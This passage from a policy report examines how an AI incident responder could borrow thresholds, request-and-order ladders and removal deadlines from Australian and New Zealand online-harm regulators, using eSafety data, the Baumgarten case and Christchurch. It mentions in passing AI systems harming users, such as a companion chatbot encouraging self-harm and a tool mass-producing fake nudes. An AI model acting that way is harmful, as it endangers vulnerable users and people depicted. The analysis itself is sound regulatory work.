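The test is useful for finding gaps, but it is weak evidence that the eight criteria work. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and did the scoring, and they accept that other assessors might judge some cases differently. Nobody independent had decided beforehand which incidents should be escalated, so there are no independent judgments to compare the results with. All ten incidents were notable enough to attract attention, so the test cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in an ordinary week.

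The scoring of the Grok and psychological-harm cases also looks inconsistent. The team escalated both at the severity step, which requires level 4, yet neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the criteria have no rule for combining those scores, so the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgment. They may well have been right, but another team following the same written rules could have rated the cases level 3 and not escalated them.

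### Why current rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues use these cases and the wording of current laws to identify four design faults in escalation rules: waiting for confirmed harm, judging each event alone, using criteria that nobody can measure, and treating continuing harm as a single event.

Waiting for confirmed harm fails when the developer can see the cause but not the result. If a model helps someone with a weapon, the developer has the conversation in its logs but can't see what the person does next. Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. These conditions keep the exception narrow, which matters because a rule covering every conceivable danger would generate more reports than the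 responder could handle.

Judging each event alone misses harm that builds up. One fake nude might score 2 or 3 for severity, but a feature that produces thousands an hour is a much larger problem. SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for combining incidents. DORA, the EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms, does require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues adopt that idea and allow three kinds of shared cause: technical, capability and contextual.

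Online-harm regulators have not solved this problem either. Rickard's review proposed that eSafety consider the cumulative harm that online hate does to adults and gain powers against "volumetric attacks", in which many people abuse one target at once. The Australian Government deferred both proposals, saying that cumulative harm is subjective and that a lasting definition of a volumetric attack would need careful testing.

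*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. Under the Australian Government's September draft of that law, if someone reposted bullying or abusive material within six months of a removal notice, eSafety could order its removal again without the victim first having to complain to the platform. Cropping the material or posting a screenshot of it would not make it new. An AI responder could use the same principle. Once it has established that a fault in a model is dangerous, later reports of that fault should not need a fresh assessment.

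The complaint about unmeasurable tests applies mainly to the EU AI Act. Before a developer can report a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, someone has to list those duties, decide what breaches each one and work out how a breach would appear in the developer's data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is easier to understand, but developers have no agreed measure of it. DORA takes a middle course, with several modest numerical thresholds that a company can check within hours, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000. These would suit AI failures that interrupt a service better than those that cause psychological harm, because nobody yet has comparable units for such harm.

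Some harms are continuous, so a report can't describe them as events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Counting this as an incident would mean declaring one every week, but excluding it would leave a harm that affects half a million people outside the rules. Gomez and colleagues propose an approach from banking, where firms expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A responder would agree categories of harm with developers, collect figures continuously and react to an abnormal change.

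This is probably the right model for chatbots, but it will take years to build. OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping things under different names, and they publish figures only occasionally, as research results. Public records are a poor substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. Incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, and 57% of the months studied had none. The paper concludes that the state of a risk cannot be determined by applying a statistical model to such data alone, and that a panel of experts should decide with the model's help. Until developers supply regular figures, a responder should treat a rise in reports as a reason to convene people who know the technology, not as an automatic trigger for action.

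### One hundred invented reports

A made-up example shows what a threshold costs. Suppose that a responder receives 100 reports in a week:

- 60 concern wrong answers, billing disputes and lost accounts.
- 24 describe the same companion chatbot encouraging users to harm themselves, with no serious injury so far.
- 12 describe unrelated harms of moderate severity, such as a fraud carried out with a cloned voice.
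- 3 describe serious near misses, including an engineer's report that someone has copied a model's weights.
- 1 describes a death.

Reading a report takes 15 minutes and assessing one fully takes ten hours. A member of staff works 35 hours a week.

| Rule for full assessment | Hours | Staff needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold: death or serious injury | 35 | 1 | All 3 near misses, the chatbot and the 12 moderate harms |
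| Low threshold: AI caused harm or nearly did | 425 | 12 | Nothing, but staff assess the chatbot 24 times |
| Low threshold, with related reports grouped | 205 | 6 | Nothing |
| Low threshold, grouped, with a one-hour check first | 102 | 3 | Possibly something among the 12 moderate harms |

The grouped rows allow 20 hours for the chatbot because a case with 24 witnesses takes longer than a case with one. In the last row, staff spend an hour on each of the 17 separate matters, then fully assess only the death, the near misses and the chatbot.

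The high threshold takes little staff time, but it misses the two matters where early action could do the most good, the stolen weights and the chatbot. None of the 100 reports would meet SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The low threshold catches everything, but it would overwhelm a small agency if staff treated each report as a separate case. Grouping alone halves the work. Adding a short check reduces it to what three people can handle, but they might dismiss a moderate harm that turns out to be the start of something worse.

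The totals depend on the assumptions. If the 24 chatbot reports had concerned 24 unrelated products, for example, grouping them would have saved nothing. But a faulty AI product usually has many users, so related reports should be common.

### Separate thresholds for looking and compelling

A responder should therefore set a low threshold for looking into a report and a higher one for compelling a company to act. The possibility that an AI system caused serious harm, or nearly did, should be enough to open a case, without proof of harm or intent. A mistake at this stage wastes a few hours of staff time.

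A mistaken order does much more harm, because withdrawing a model can disrupt millions of people who were using it harmlessly. Henderson's worry about overreach is a serious one here. The responder should need evidence that serious harm has occurred or is likely, and should need more evidence for more demanding orders. An order to keep logs for 30 days is a small burden on a developer, so a credible report should be enough to justify one. An order to switch off a feature needs much more evidence, and an order to withdraw a whole model needs the most.

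eSafety already works roughly like this. Its investigators review complaints that will never meet the statutory threshold, and they can still alert a platform to worrying material, such as references to self-harm, under the platform's own rules. In 2024–25 it sent 219 complaint notifications about adult abuse, although only 123 complaints passed the test, so many of those messages probably concerned material that it had no power to remove.

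The AI laws would need to change more. A developer's duty to report should follow the low threshold, since the purpose of a report is to let someone look into it. Most of SB 53's triggers instead require harm to have occurred first. Lowering them would not necessarily overwhelm the responder, because SB 53 covers only a handful of developers. Even if each filed a report every week, handling those reports would take less work than handling the public's complaints about lost accounts.

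## Getting the harm stopped: requests, notices and orders

When eSafety acts on a complaint, it usually begins by asking the platform to remove the material. This is quick and often works, but it led to a dispute over one post on X, in which the Federal Court had to consider when a regulator's request amounts to an order. An AI incident responder would face the same question, because it too would get much of what it wants from developers by asking.

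### From a request to a court

eSafety's powers form a ladder, which is easiest to follow in the scheme for abuse of adults:

1. A complaint notification, formerly called a complaint alert, points out that a post may break the platform's own rules. The post need not meet the statutory threshold.
2. eSafety can send a service provider notification only if the material meets the threshold. The platform still decides whether to remove it.
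3. A removal notice gives the platform 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows, to take all reasonable steps to remove the material. eSafety can also send one to the company that hosts the material or to the person who posted it.
4. A platform that ignores a removal notice risks a civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units, the unit in which Australian law sets fines. At 2025 rates that was A$165,000 for an individual and A$825,000 for a company.
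5. Besides seeking that penalty in the Federal Court, eSafety can ask the court to make a company stop providing a service altogether.

Removal notices are much harder to issue than requests. For adult abuse, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Baumgarten and eSafety Commissioner (Guidance and Appeals Panel)* (2025) lists five conditions for issuing one. The material must have appeared on the service and meet the legal test. Someone must have complained about it to the platform, the platform must have left it up for 48 hours, and someone must have complained to eSafety. Even if eSafety then acts at once, the platform has another 24 hours to comply, so removal can take three days from the complaint to the platform.

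An order also takes more paperwork, because eSafety has to draft the notice and a statement of reasons. Only staff with delegated authority can issue the notice, and in June 2024 one person in the adult abuse team had that authority. Any investigator could send a complaint notification without asking a manager.

### How seldom eSafety gives orders

eSafety rarely went beyond the first step between July 2021 and December 2025, according to figures it released under freedom of information law.

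| Scheme | Complaints | Informal requests | Service provider notifications | Removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child cyberbullying | 11,573 | 2,618 | 250 | 3 |
| Intimate images | 32,133 | 10,237 | 8 | 22 |
| Adult cyber abuse | 14,370 | 1,423 | 103 | 22 |
| Illegal and restricted content | 66,833 | 3,590 | 0 | 74 |
| All four schemes | 124,909 | 17,868 | 361 | 121 |

eSafety issued about one removal notice for every thousand complaints, and sent nearly 150 informal requests for each notice. It never used its power to make an app store withdraw an app. Intimate images are the most striking case, because most of those complaints meet the threshold and eSafety could often have ordered removal. It sent over 10,000 requests and 22 notices.

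The table leaves out some of eSafety's work. In 2024–25 it sent 5,653 notifications about child sexual abuse material on foreign servers to INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, so that a hotline nearer the source could act. Many other complaints need no contact with a platform, for example because the material is already gone.

The counts of requests are also less reliable than they look. For intimate images in 2024–25, the annual report by ACMA and eSafety gives 422 informal requests, while the released table gives 775. For the other three schemes, the two sources agree to within one request. Neither explains the gap, but one may count messages and the other cases. The annual report also says that eSafety did not need to issue formal notices about intimate images that year, but its appendix lists a removal notice to a hosting company. Because eSafety issues so few orders, most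 of its action on platforms consists of requests, and an outsider cannot tell how many it made in one of its main schemes.

The last step, enforcement in court, is almost untested. In February 2026, eSafety's published list of legal proceedings included three enforcement cases it had brought. Only one concerned a removal notice to a platform, issued to X in April 2024 over violent material, and eSafety had dropped that case.

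### Why platforms agree to requests

These figures have two possible explanations. Platforms may agree to requests because they know an order could follow, in which case a responder without strong powers would achieve little. Or they may remove the material because it breaks their own rules, and eSafety's message only alerts someone who can act. A responder with a good reputation could then do much of its work by emailing platforms.

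The adult scheme gives some support to the second reading. In 2024–25, eSafety often wrote to platforms about material that it could not have ordered them to remove. Platforms removed the material after nearly 79% of complaint notifications, which shows that requests can work even when the regulator cannot order removal. The rate for service provider notifications was lower, at 66%, but there were only 44 of them and they may have concerned harder cases, so the difference does not show that formal notices work less well.

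X's behaviour suggests that a company's attitude greatly affects whether it complies with requests. An eSafety manager told the Administrative Review Tribunal that X "very rarely" complied with requests sent through its legal portal, and was by far the least likely of the major services to remove anything. X faced the same law and fines as its competitors, so if fear of an order were the main reason for complying, X should have complied about as often as they did.

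The first reading fits better when the harm comes from the product itself. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) records formal warnings to the providers of two kinds of service. One was OmeTV, an app that connects strangers by video, and the other was a group of websites that make fake nudes with AI, some of them among the most visited of their kind in the world. Both providers suspended those services in Australia. The warnings enforced industry codes and did not concern individual complaints. A polite request to the second provider would probably have failed, because a website for making fake nudes is unlikely to have a rule against them.

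New Zealand is an imperfect test of how well requests work on their own. Netsafe cannot issue orders, but its requests have some legal backing, and its 95% resolution rate does not measure how often content is removed.

The Harmful Digital Communications Act gives hosts, meaning the platforms and websites that carry the material, a reason to cooperate. A host that follows a set procedure is protected from civil and criminal proceedings over the material:

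1. The complainant, or Netsafe on their behalf, sends the host a notice of complaint.
2. The host has 48 hours to pass the notice to the author, who then has 48 hours to reply.
3. If the author agrees to removal or does not reply, or if the host cannot reach the author, the host takes the material down.
4. If the author objects, the host can leave the material up and keep its protection.

A complainant can go to the District Court once Netsafe has had a reasonable chance to deal with the complaint. The judge must find that there has been a serious or repeated breach of the Act's communication principles, or the threat of a serious one, and that it has caused or is likely to cause serious emotional distress. The court can then order the author to remove the material, publish a correction or apologise. It can order a host to remove the material or to identify an anonymous author to the court.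 Defying an order is a crime, but the maximum fine for a company is NZ$20,000.

A fine of that size would matter little to a global platform. If platforms cooperate with Netsafe, their own rules, the legal protection and the wish to avoid trouble are more likely reasons. Netsafe's experience therefore gives some support to the second reading, but we can't be sure without figures on how often platforms removed the material.

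For AI, this suggests that requests would often work with the large developers, whose terms already forbid most of the uses a responder would complain about. The responder would need orders mainly for companies that profit from the harm and for disputes with developers that honestly believe their products are safe. There may be few such cases, but a responder limited to requests would fail in nearly all of them.

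### The Baumgarten case

On 29 May 2024 Celine Baumgarten, an Australian campaigner, posted a video on X and Instagram. In it she named a Melbourne primary school teacher and criticised the teacher for organising a "Queer Club" for pupils. Two days later a friend of the teacher complained to eSafety.

Samantha Caruana, the investigator who took the case, considered it on Monday 3 June. She thought the post met the part of the adult test about menacing, harassing or offensive material, but not the part about intent to cause serious harm. eSafety therefore had no power to order removal, and Caruana had no authority to issue a removal notice in any case.

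At 6:05 that evening she sent X a complaint alert through its Legal Requests Portal, which X reserves for valid legal demands from governments and others. She gave the legal basis as section 7 of the Online Safety Act, which defines adult cyber abuse. The alert said that eSafety was responsible for "ensuring the rapid removal of such material" and that the post might break X's rules, but it did not say that X was free to refuse.

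X blocked the post in Australia at 7:18, one hour and 13 minutes later. It told the post's author, Baumgarten, that it had done this to comply with Australian law. But two days later, eSafety told the complainant that X had removed the post for breaking X's policies.

Instagram also received an alert and found no breach of its rules. According to eSafety's records, Instagram's owner, Meta, removed the post on 16 June without further contact from eSafety.

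Baumgarten asked a tribunal to review what she presumed was a removal notice. Australian law gives authors the right to seek such a review, but eSafety replied that there was nothing to review because it had never issued a notice. In August, X restored the post, saying it had withheld the post "in error".

At the hearing, the acting manager of eSafety's adult abuse team agreed that eSafety had wanted the post removed, although its investigator had concluded that it was not cyber abuse. He said the team sent a few hundred informal alerts a year and had issued three or four removal notices in the previous twelve months. He also accepted that X could have taken a message sent through the portal as a legal demand.

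In February 2025 the tribunal ruled that the alert was a removal notice. It based this on what the message would convey to a reasonable recipient, regardless of what Caruana intended. It also relied on a 1979 customs case in which a court had allowed review of a decision that the official had no power to make. Without that principle, an agency could escape review by exceeding its powers. Three weeks later the tribunal set the decision aside. eSafety had accepted that this was inevitable once the alert counted as a notice.

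eSafety appealed and lost. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), three judges dismissed the appeal on 18 February 2026. They did not decide whether eSafety may send informal requests at all. One of them, Justice Horan, was inclined to think that it may, and said that the result might have been different if the message had clearly stated that it was not a removal notice.

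### The argument over informal requests

eSafety defends informal requests as a way to stop harm quickly while putting less of a burden on companies. The Baumgarten case itself shows the difference in speed, since X took 73 minutes over the alert and would have had 24 hours to obey an order. eSafety also told the tribunal that regulators commonly try cooperation before compulsion, which the tribunal's president, Justice Kyrou, was generally willing to accept.

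But Kyrou distinguished between requests that affect only the company and requests that also affect someone else. A bank that agrees to change its own practices at a regulator's suggestion gives up only its own rights. When X agreed to block the post, the loss fell on Baumgarten, who had no part in the exchange. She would have had a right of review if eSafety had issued a removal notice, but its informal request could have left her without one.

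Kyrou found other weaknesses. The Act did not expressly provide for these complaint alerts. eSafety had no clear criteria for sending one, so individual investigators decided based on how serious they thought a breach of the platform's rules was. eSafety gave no written reasons and did not tell the author of any right of review. Kyrou recommended that Parliament consider new legislation.

In *The Government is not the same as us*, law professor Janina Boughey (2026) argues that a request from an official is never like a request from an ordinary person, because people obey perceived authority whether or not a law backs it. Parliament set a high threshold to protect free speech, and she thinks eSafety's staff should not be able to set a lower one by asking informally.

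Her first point is convincing here, because the message came through a legal portal and cited an Act. It is weaker as a general rule, because X often ignored eSafety's other requests. Her second point is harder to answer, because eSafety aimed to remove a post that Parliament had not allowed it to remove.

The court ruled on whether Baumgarten could have the decision reviewed, and it did not ban informal requests. Henderson, writing as the opposition's communications spokesperson in *Albanese Government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers*, said the court had found that the regulator was operating outside its powers. The ruling does not support that claim, although eSafety had conceded that it could not lawfully order this post's removal.

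After the tribunal's decision, eSafety changed its template to say that a complaint notification is not a legal notice. It also began using service provider notifications more, and the effect on its figures is large.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult abuse: informal requests | 382 | 219 | 5 |
| Adult abuse: service provider notifications | 1 | 44 | 57 |
| Adult abuse: removal notices | 3 | 6 | 7 |
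| Cyberbullying: informal requests | 820 | 806 | 113 |
| Cyberbullying: service provider notifications | 0 | 107 | 143 |
| Cyberbullying: removal notices | 0 | 2 | 1 |

eSafety has almost stopped making informal requests about adult abuse. Notifications have replaced only some of them, because eSafety can send a notification only when the material meets the threshold. In 2024–25 it sent platforms 269 requests, notifications and removal notices about adult abuse. In the next six months it sent 69, about half the previous rate, although complaints were arriving faster. Some people who complained about material below the threshold have presumably lost help they would have received before.

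The change may not fully solve the problem Baumgarten exposed either. Her right of review came from the rules on removal notices. An author whose post is removed after a service provider notification may still have no decision to challenge, because the platform will have acted voluntarily. New Zealand's procedure for hosts protects authors better, because they hear of the complaint and can object before the host removes the post.

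### What a responder could ask a developer to do

A request to a platform usually concerns one post. With AI, the responder would have to choose among several ways of stopping a harm, and the developer is not always the company that can carry them out.

| Action | Who can do it | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | The developer, or the company that runs the product or its servers | The developer has no logs from other people's copies, but whoever runs a copy may have some |
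| Restrict accounts | The developer or platform that issues them | Fails, because someone with a copy needs no account |
| Add a safeguard, such as a filter on requests | The developer or the company that runs the product | Works only where the operator adopts it, and a user can remove it from a copy |
| Switch off a feature | The company that runs the product | Works on a hosted service but not on private copies |
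| Roll back to an earlier version | The developer, or a company that can choose which version it uses | Fails for existing copies |
| Suspend the deployment | The developer, the company that runs the product or its cloud provider | Can end a hosted service or new downloads, but existing copies keep working |

The right choice depends on the cause of the harm. If a few people are misusing a model, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, restricting their accounts stops them without affecting anyone else, at least until they open new ones. Restricting accounts would have done little about the Grok images, because thousands of people were using a feature available to all of them. In that case, the responder would want a safeguard added or the feature switched off.

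Rolling back to an earlier version suits a harm that began with an update, such as a chatbot starting to encourage self-harm. But that version may contain security faults that the update fixed, and other companies may have built products that need the newer one. The responder should ask the developer what else a rollback would change before requesting one.

The responder should ask the developer to preserve logs in its first message, even though this does not stop any harm. If the developer deletes conversations on a schedule, the evidence of what went wrong could be gone after a week spent discussing the right remedy. If the incident involves an AI agent, the responder may also need someone to cancel the agent's passwords and access tokens. The services that issued them can do this even if the agent's operator cannot be found.

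Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer cannot control the copies. An order to suspend the model would be pointless if thousands of people had already downloaded it. The developer could still stop offering the files, publish a corrected version and warn the companies it knows are using the old one. These steps would slow the spread and protect careful users, but they would not stop someone who wanted the dangerous version, and the same is true of stolen weights.

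The responder would therefore need legal powers over developers and also over the companies that run copies as a service, rent out the computers or host the files for download. eSafety's practice supports this. Of its 121 removal notices, 53 went to hosting companies, 65 to platforms and other online services, and 3 to individuals. It also sent 15 notices telling search engines to delete links. When a website will not cooperate, the company that keeps it online may be easier to identify and more willing to act.

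### Putting requests on a legal footing

Informal requests to AI developers could affect many more outsiders than eSafety's requests do. Suppose a responder emails a developer about fraud committed with its voice-cloning feature, and the developer switches the feature off that night. This stops the fraud, but it also shuts down a service that lets people who have lost their voices speak in something like their own. Those users receive no notice or reasons. If they complain, the developer and the responder can each blame the other, because the government requested action but the developer decided to take it.

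Developers may also find such requests harder to refuse than platforms do. A responder would deal repeatedly with the same few large companies, and each would know that the official making a request might later assess its incident reports. That makes the requests effective, but also less voluntary.

Informal requests should remain available, because an order will often be too slow and the responder may be wrong about the remedy. Discussing a request lets the developer suggest a better one. The law should state that the responder may make requests, what they may cover and how strong the evidence must be. The threshold can be lower than for an order. But if Parliament has decided that some kinds of harm do not justify interference, the responder should not be able to use requests to address them.

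The second step of the ladder should be stronger than eSafety's service provider notification, which a platform can ignore. An AI developer that receives a formal notice should have to reply by a fixed date, saying what it has done or why it disagrees. eSafety already has a weaker power like this, which lets it ask a company to provide certain information about safety measures within 30 days. If the company refuses, eSafety cannot seek a fine, but it can issue a statement of non-compliance. eSafety used this power to request information from seven companies in late 2024 while preparing a report on age checks. A similar requirement would make sense for AI incidents, but with a deadline much shorter than 30 days.

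The first line of every request should make clear whether the company is free to refuse, and the request should go through a channel both sides have agreed on in advance. eSafety said it used X's legal portal partly because X might not notice a message in its general portal. That is understandable, but the choice helped turn a request into an order. In an afternoon, a developer and a responder could set up a separate address for voluntary requests.

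The responder should keep an exact copy of each request it sends. In the Baumgarten case, the tribunal had to work out which boxes the investigator had filled in, because eSafety had its draft text but no copy of the completed form. The record should also include the evidence, the name of the official who approved the request and what the company did. Published totals should use one definition, so that two official documents do not report different figures, such as 422 and 775, for the same thing.

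A request that leads a company to act should be open to review, just as an order would be. The company should be able to seek that review, and so should people who lose an account or service they depend on. Someone who reported serious harm should be able to challenge a refusal to act. The responder can require the developer to post a notice in the product saying what has changed, who asked for it and how to object, since it can't notify millions of users one by one.

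Review should normally come after the company has acted, so that it does not delay urgent work, and it should be quick. Baumgarten applied to the tribunal within a week of X removing her post, then waited eight months for a ruling that it could hear her case. By then X had restored the post.

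## Acting in time: deadlines and emergencies

Online-harm laws often give a company a fixed time to remove material, from one hour to two days. These deadlines cover only the last part of the delay, because the clock starts after someone has found and reported the material. The effect of an hour's delay also depends on the harm, since a post usually does most of its damage soon after it appears, whereas a faulty AI feature keeps doing damage for as long as it runs.

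### When the clock starts

| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Who judges the material first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Online Safety Act | 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows | A removal notice from eSafety | eSafety |
| United States: Take It Down Act, intimate images | 48 hours | A valid request to the platform | The platform |
| United Kingdom: Crime and Policing Act 2026, intimate images | As soon as reasonably practicable, and at most 48 hours | A report to the platform | The platform |
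| European Union: regulation on terrorist content | One hour | A removal order from a national authority | The authority |

The Australian and EU limits are the shortest, but an official has to examine the material before either time limit begins. In Australia that can take days, since eSafety's target even for critical investigations is two business days. Under the EU rule, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority that decides a post is terrorist content sends the company an order, and the company then has an hour to remove the post or block access to it across the EU. If the company has never received such an order, the authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending the first one, except in an emergency.

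American and British victims can trigger the deadline themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator, enforces the US law, which has bound platforms since 19 May 2026. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

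The British duty is broader because it extends to images that are "substantially the same", according to a UK government policy paper, so cropping a picture should not be enough to evade it. But it is also looser, because it requires proportionate systems designed to meet the limit, so one late removal might not prove a breach. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) adds that search services have the same 48-hour limit, and that a company commits a crime if it defies a formal Ofcom decision about intimate images.

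Nobody can yet say how well the British rule works. The Act comes into force in stages, and Ofcom was only starting to consult on the 48-hour limit in late November (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images*).

Evidence of compliance with the other three rules is limited. eSafety reports a 98% success rate in getting intimate images taken down, but does not say how long removal takes. Most of those removals follow informal requests, to which the 24-hour limit does not apply. The FTC has opened a complaints website and sent warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, but neither shows how often platforms are late. The European Commission's first review of the EU rule counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023 and found that most led to quick removal.

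Older laws in Germany and Austria produced better figures. They gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days to remove other illegal content. In 2022, platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of a notification (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*). These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a large company can usually meet a one-day limit.

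Truong and colleagues also measured how long illegal content had been online before its removal, using records that platforms filed with the EU in 2024. The average was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They left out X because its data looked suspicious. More than nine in ten of the YouTube cases concerned copyright, so we can infer little from its average about violent or sexual material. On TikTok, intimate images had been up for about 6 days and terrorist material for 8.

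Platforms say they typically act within a day of a notification, so much of this delay must come before anyone notifies them, and a tighter deadline would not shorten that part. An AI incident responder should therefore record when the harm in each case began, when the company learned of it and when the harm stopped. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and let the victim track it, which would also settle disputes about when the deadline period began.

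### How much harm a deadline can prevent

Suppose that the harm from a post fades with a half-life *H*, so that half of the harm still to come happens in each period of that length. If the platform removes the post at time *T* after it appeared, the share of the total harm that removal prevents is:

share prevented = 2^(−*T*/*H*)

Removal at 24 hours prevents about 91% of the harm if the half-life is seven days, 50% if it is one day and 0.02% if it is two hours, because by then the remaining harm has halved twelve times.

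*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes estimates of the half-life of posts on several platforms. Putting those estimates into the formula gives these results.

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Prevented by removal at 1 hour | At 24 hours | At 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | 18% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
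| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | Under 0.01% | Almost nothing |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 44% | 19% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | Over 99% | 92% | 85% |

If this were the only factor, a 24-hour limit would be useless on Twitter and Facebook, and a one-hour limit would gain very little on YouTube.

However, the formula is too pessimistic about the fast platforms, for two reasons reflected in Schneider and Rizoiu's model. After the first rush, a few people go on finding and sharing a post for days, so the model uses a long-tailed curve, known as a power law, instead of a half-life. Posts also prompt other posts, so removing one prevents later replies to it and the replies those would have prompted.

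The calculation has three steps:

1. Let *n* be the average number of further harmful posts that one post directly prompts if nobody removes it. As long as *n* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and its average length, counting the first post, is 1/(1 − *n*).
2. Removal after a set delay cuts *n* to a smaller number, *m*. If the platform removes every later post in the chain after the same delay, the average length falls to 1/(1 − *m*).
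3. The share of the chain that removal prevents is therefore (*n* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

Schneider and Rizoiu applied this to about 758,000 tweets from late 2022 on two topics. For tweets tagged #climatescam, *n* was typically 0.75 and the half-life about seven and a half minutes. Under the simple formula, removal after 24 hours would achieve nothing. But with the long tail, about 14% of direct responses arrive after the first day, so *m* is about 0.65 and the average chain shrinks from 4 posts to about 2.8, a 29% reduction. For #americafirst, where *n* was 0.44, the reduction was 13%.

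Late removal helps most with the most contagious material. A platform could wait more than 24 hours to remove a typical #climatescam tweet and still prevent a fifth of the harm, but only 2.2 hours for an #americafirst one. An agency with few staff should not give up on a post just because it is already going viral.

These percentages come from a calculation, since nobody removed the tweets. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that harmful tweets spread like harmless ones on the same topic, and that the platform catches every follow-up in time. They also measure time from when a post appears, while the deadlines in all of the laws start later.

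Truong and colleagues later tested the effect of delay by simulating about 10,000 accounts, linked as real Twitter users were. When removal took less than nine hours on average, the amount of illegal content in circulation and the number of people who saw it fell by roughly 95% or more. When it took one day on average, views fell by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount in circulation.

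This is more encouraging than the earlier model, partly because of how the simulation works. In the simulation, an average delay of one day means half the posts are gone within about 17 hours, and deleting a post also removes it from every user's feed. Real users save copies and upload them again. Neither paper has data on what happened when a real deadline took effect. Both support the view that hours matter for fast-spreading posts, but a regulator shouldn't base a legal limit on their exact percentages.

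Spread is also an incomplete measure of harm. A fake nude that nobody has shared for a year can still turn up when an employer searches for the victim's name, so it is worth removing however late. Copies are the bigger problem. Platforms can use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of known images, to stop many of them without waiting for a report. Ofcom (2026) told platforms to have it in place for intimate images by 30 September or show that they had something equally effective.

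### Faults that keep running and releases nobody can recall

The half-life formula does not fit an AI product that produces harm at a steady rate. If the product does *r* units of harm an hour, a delay of *T* hours adds *r* × *T* units. For example, if an image tool makes 1,000 fake nudes an hour, switching it off a day sooner prevents 24,000 of them, whether the tool has been running for a day or a month. An official can sometimes say that the worst of a viral post is over, but a product with a running fault will do as much harm in the next hour as it did in the last.

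If more people use the tool each day, each day of delay does more harm than the last. When output doubles daily, one more day produces about as many images as all the previous days together. The time allowed for reporting adds to the total. If a tool produced a steady 1,000 images an hour and its developer used the whole of a 15-day limit like California's, the tool would produce 360,000 images before the developer reported to the authorities.

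The images then spread like other posts, so someone has to remove them as well. But stopping the tool should come first, because moderators who delete images while it is still running may never catch up.

When a thief copies a model's weights, or a developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, so the best chance to act is before the first copy leaves the developer. Suppose 500 people download the open-weight model on the first day and 50 a day after that. Taking the files down after a day stops the later downloads from that site, but any of the 500 can put the model back online.

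Speed still matters at that point, but the responder can do more good by warning the people the model could be used to attack than by arguing with the developer about a download page. If the model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals need to know before attackers learn to use it.

### Christchurch and the protocols that followed

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched live and the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The company took the video down soon after the police contacted Facebook.

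That was fast by the standards of any removal law but still too late, because deleting the original had little effect once people had saved it. Over the next 24 hours Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 that had got through. Recognising the copies did help, but each platform had to do it separately.

Governments and companies therefore concentrated on preparing for the next attack. In May 2019 the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, created a protocol under which members alert one another to an attacker's video and share its digital fingerprints. They first used it that October, after a man livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The EU adopted its own crisis protocol the same month.

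These arrangements help solve the copying problem faster, but only among companies that take part and can detect the material. Six years after Christchurch, eSafety (2025) questioned Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit about terrorist and violent extremist material and still found shortfalls in how they detected and removed it.

New Zealand also changed its law. Since February 2022, the Chief Censor, who decides which publications are illegal, has been able to make an immediate interim decision when material is likely to be harmful. The interim decision lasts for up to 20 working days while the office prepares a full decision. Government inspectors can order an online host to take down illegal material, and a court can impose a penalty of up to NZ$200,000 if the host refuses. Netsafe has no role in this process. Parliament dropped a proposal for a national internet filter from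 the bill that changed the law.

The interim decision is the part most worth copying for AI, because it lets an official act on an initial assessment without treating it as final.

### Blocking access in Australia

After Christchurch, Australian internet providers blocked some websites that hosted the video, at first on their own initiative. The Online Safety Act 2021 gave eSafety the power to respond to such events by asking or requiring providers to block material that shows or promotes extreme violence, such as murder or torture, if the material is likely to cause significant harm to the Australian community. A mandatory block can last up to three months.

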